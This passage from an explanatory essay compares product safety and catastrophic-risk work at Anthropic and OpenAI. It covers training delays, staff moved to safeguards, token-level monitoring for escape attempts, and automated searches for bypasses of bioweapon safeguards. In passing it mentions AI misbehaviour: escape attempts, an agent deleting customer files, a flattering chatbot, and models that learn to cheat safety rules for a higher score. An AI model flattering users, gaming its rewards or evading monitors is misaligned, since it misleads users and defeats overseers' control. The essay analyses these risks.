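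Anthropic's behaviour in November points the other way. The company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, meaning how well the model follows its users' intentions and human values. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later ones. This wait restricts the company's own research and requires no extra testing of the products that customers use.

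Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others from model-building teams. If work on catastrophic risks were taking resources from the safety of ordinary products, we might expect those staff to have come from the teams that protect users. The transfer therefore probably slowed model development more than it weakened protections for users. Commercial pressure doesn't always favour haste. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks.

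### Do the two kinds of safety help each other?

Work on severe risks may make ordinary products safer. A system that records what a model does and flags suspicious actions can catch fraud as well as an escape attempt. OpenAI's new monitoring examines every token (a small piece of text) that a model reads or writes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Since 7 August it has covered all use of Astra with outside tools, so it could also detect an AI agent deleting a customer's files, if OpenAI has trained it to look for that.

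Anthropic has made similar progress against attempts to trick its models. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that searches for ways around the safeguards against biological weapons. The goal was to match or beat the hundreds of outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay people for finding such weaknesses, and the company reached it in October 2026. The same method might find ways around protections for suicidal users, but success with biological weapons doesn't establish that. Harm to a vulnerable person is harder to define than a request for help with a pathogen, because it can build up over weeks of messages that each look innocent.

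Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes a broader argument for a "Race to the Top". He says that when a company adopts a responsible practice, job candidates and sometimes customers choose the company for that reason, and competitors copy the practice to win them back. This could spread ordinary safety practices as easily as protections against catastrophe. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Critics doubt that the strategy works even against catastrophic risks. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, some of whom argue that the company has pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors.

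The line between minor and severe harm is also less firm than it looks in a framework, because harms below it can add up, as small nuclear risks do over many crises. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and causes grave injury to five in every million each year. That is 5,000 people, enough to match the number in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, though no single event would look like a catastrophe. OpenAI's framework might still exclude the capability responsible, for example because the harm wasn't novel.

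A company can also misclassify a dangerous model as safe, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in. If its tests catch 90% of dangerous models and it builds four of them, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will get only the lighter checks. Better tests reduce that chance, and decent checks on the models that pass reduce the risk from any dangerous ones the tests miss.

Small faults can also be early signs of large ones. ChatGPT became too flattering partly because OpenAI had given more weight to users' approval in training, and a model can win approval without being helpful. Mills describes researchers' fear of a more serious version, in which capable models learn to bypass safety rules because cheating earns a higher score. The training problem is similar in both cases, though a flattering chatbot is much easier to catch and correct. A company that ignored the flattery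 because it could not cause mass deaths would miss a low-risk chance to learn how its training goes wrong.
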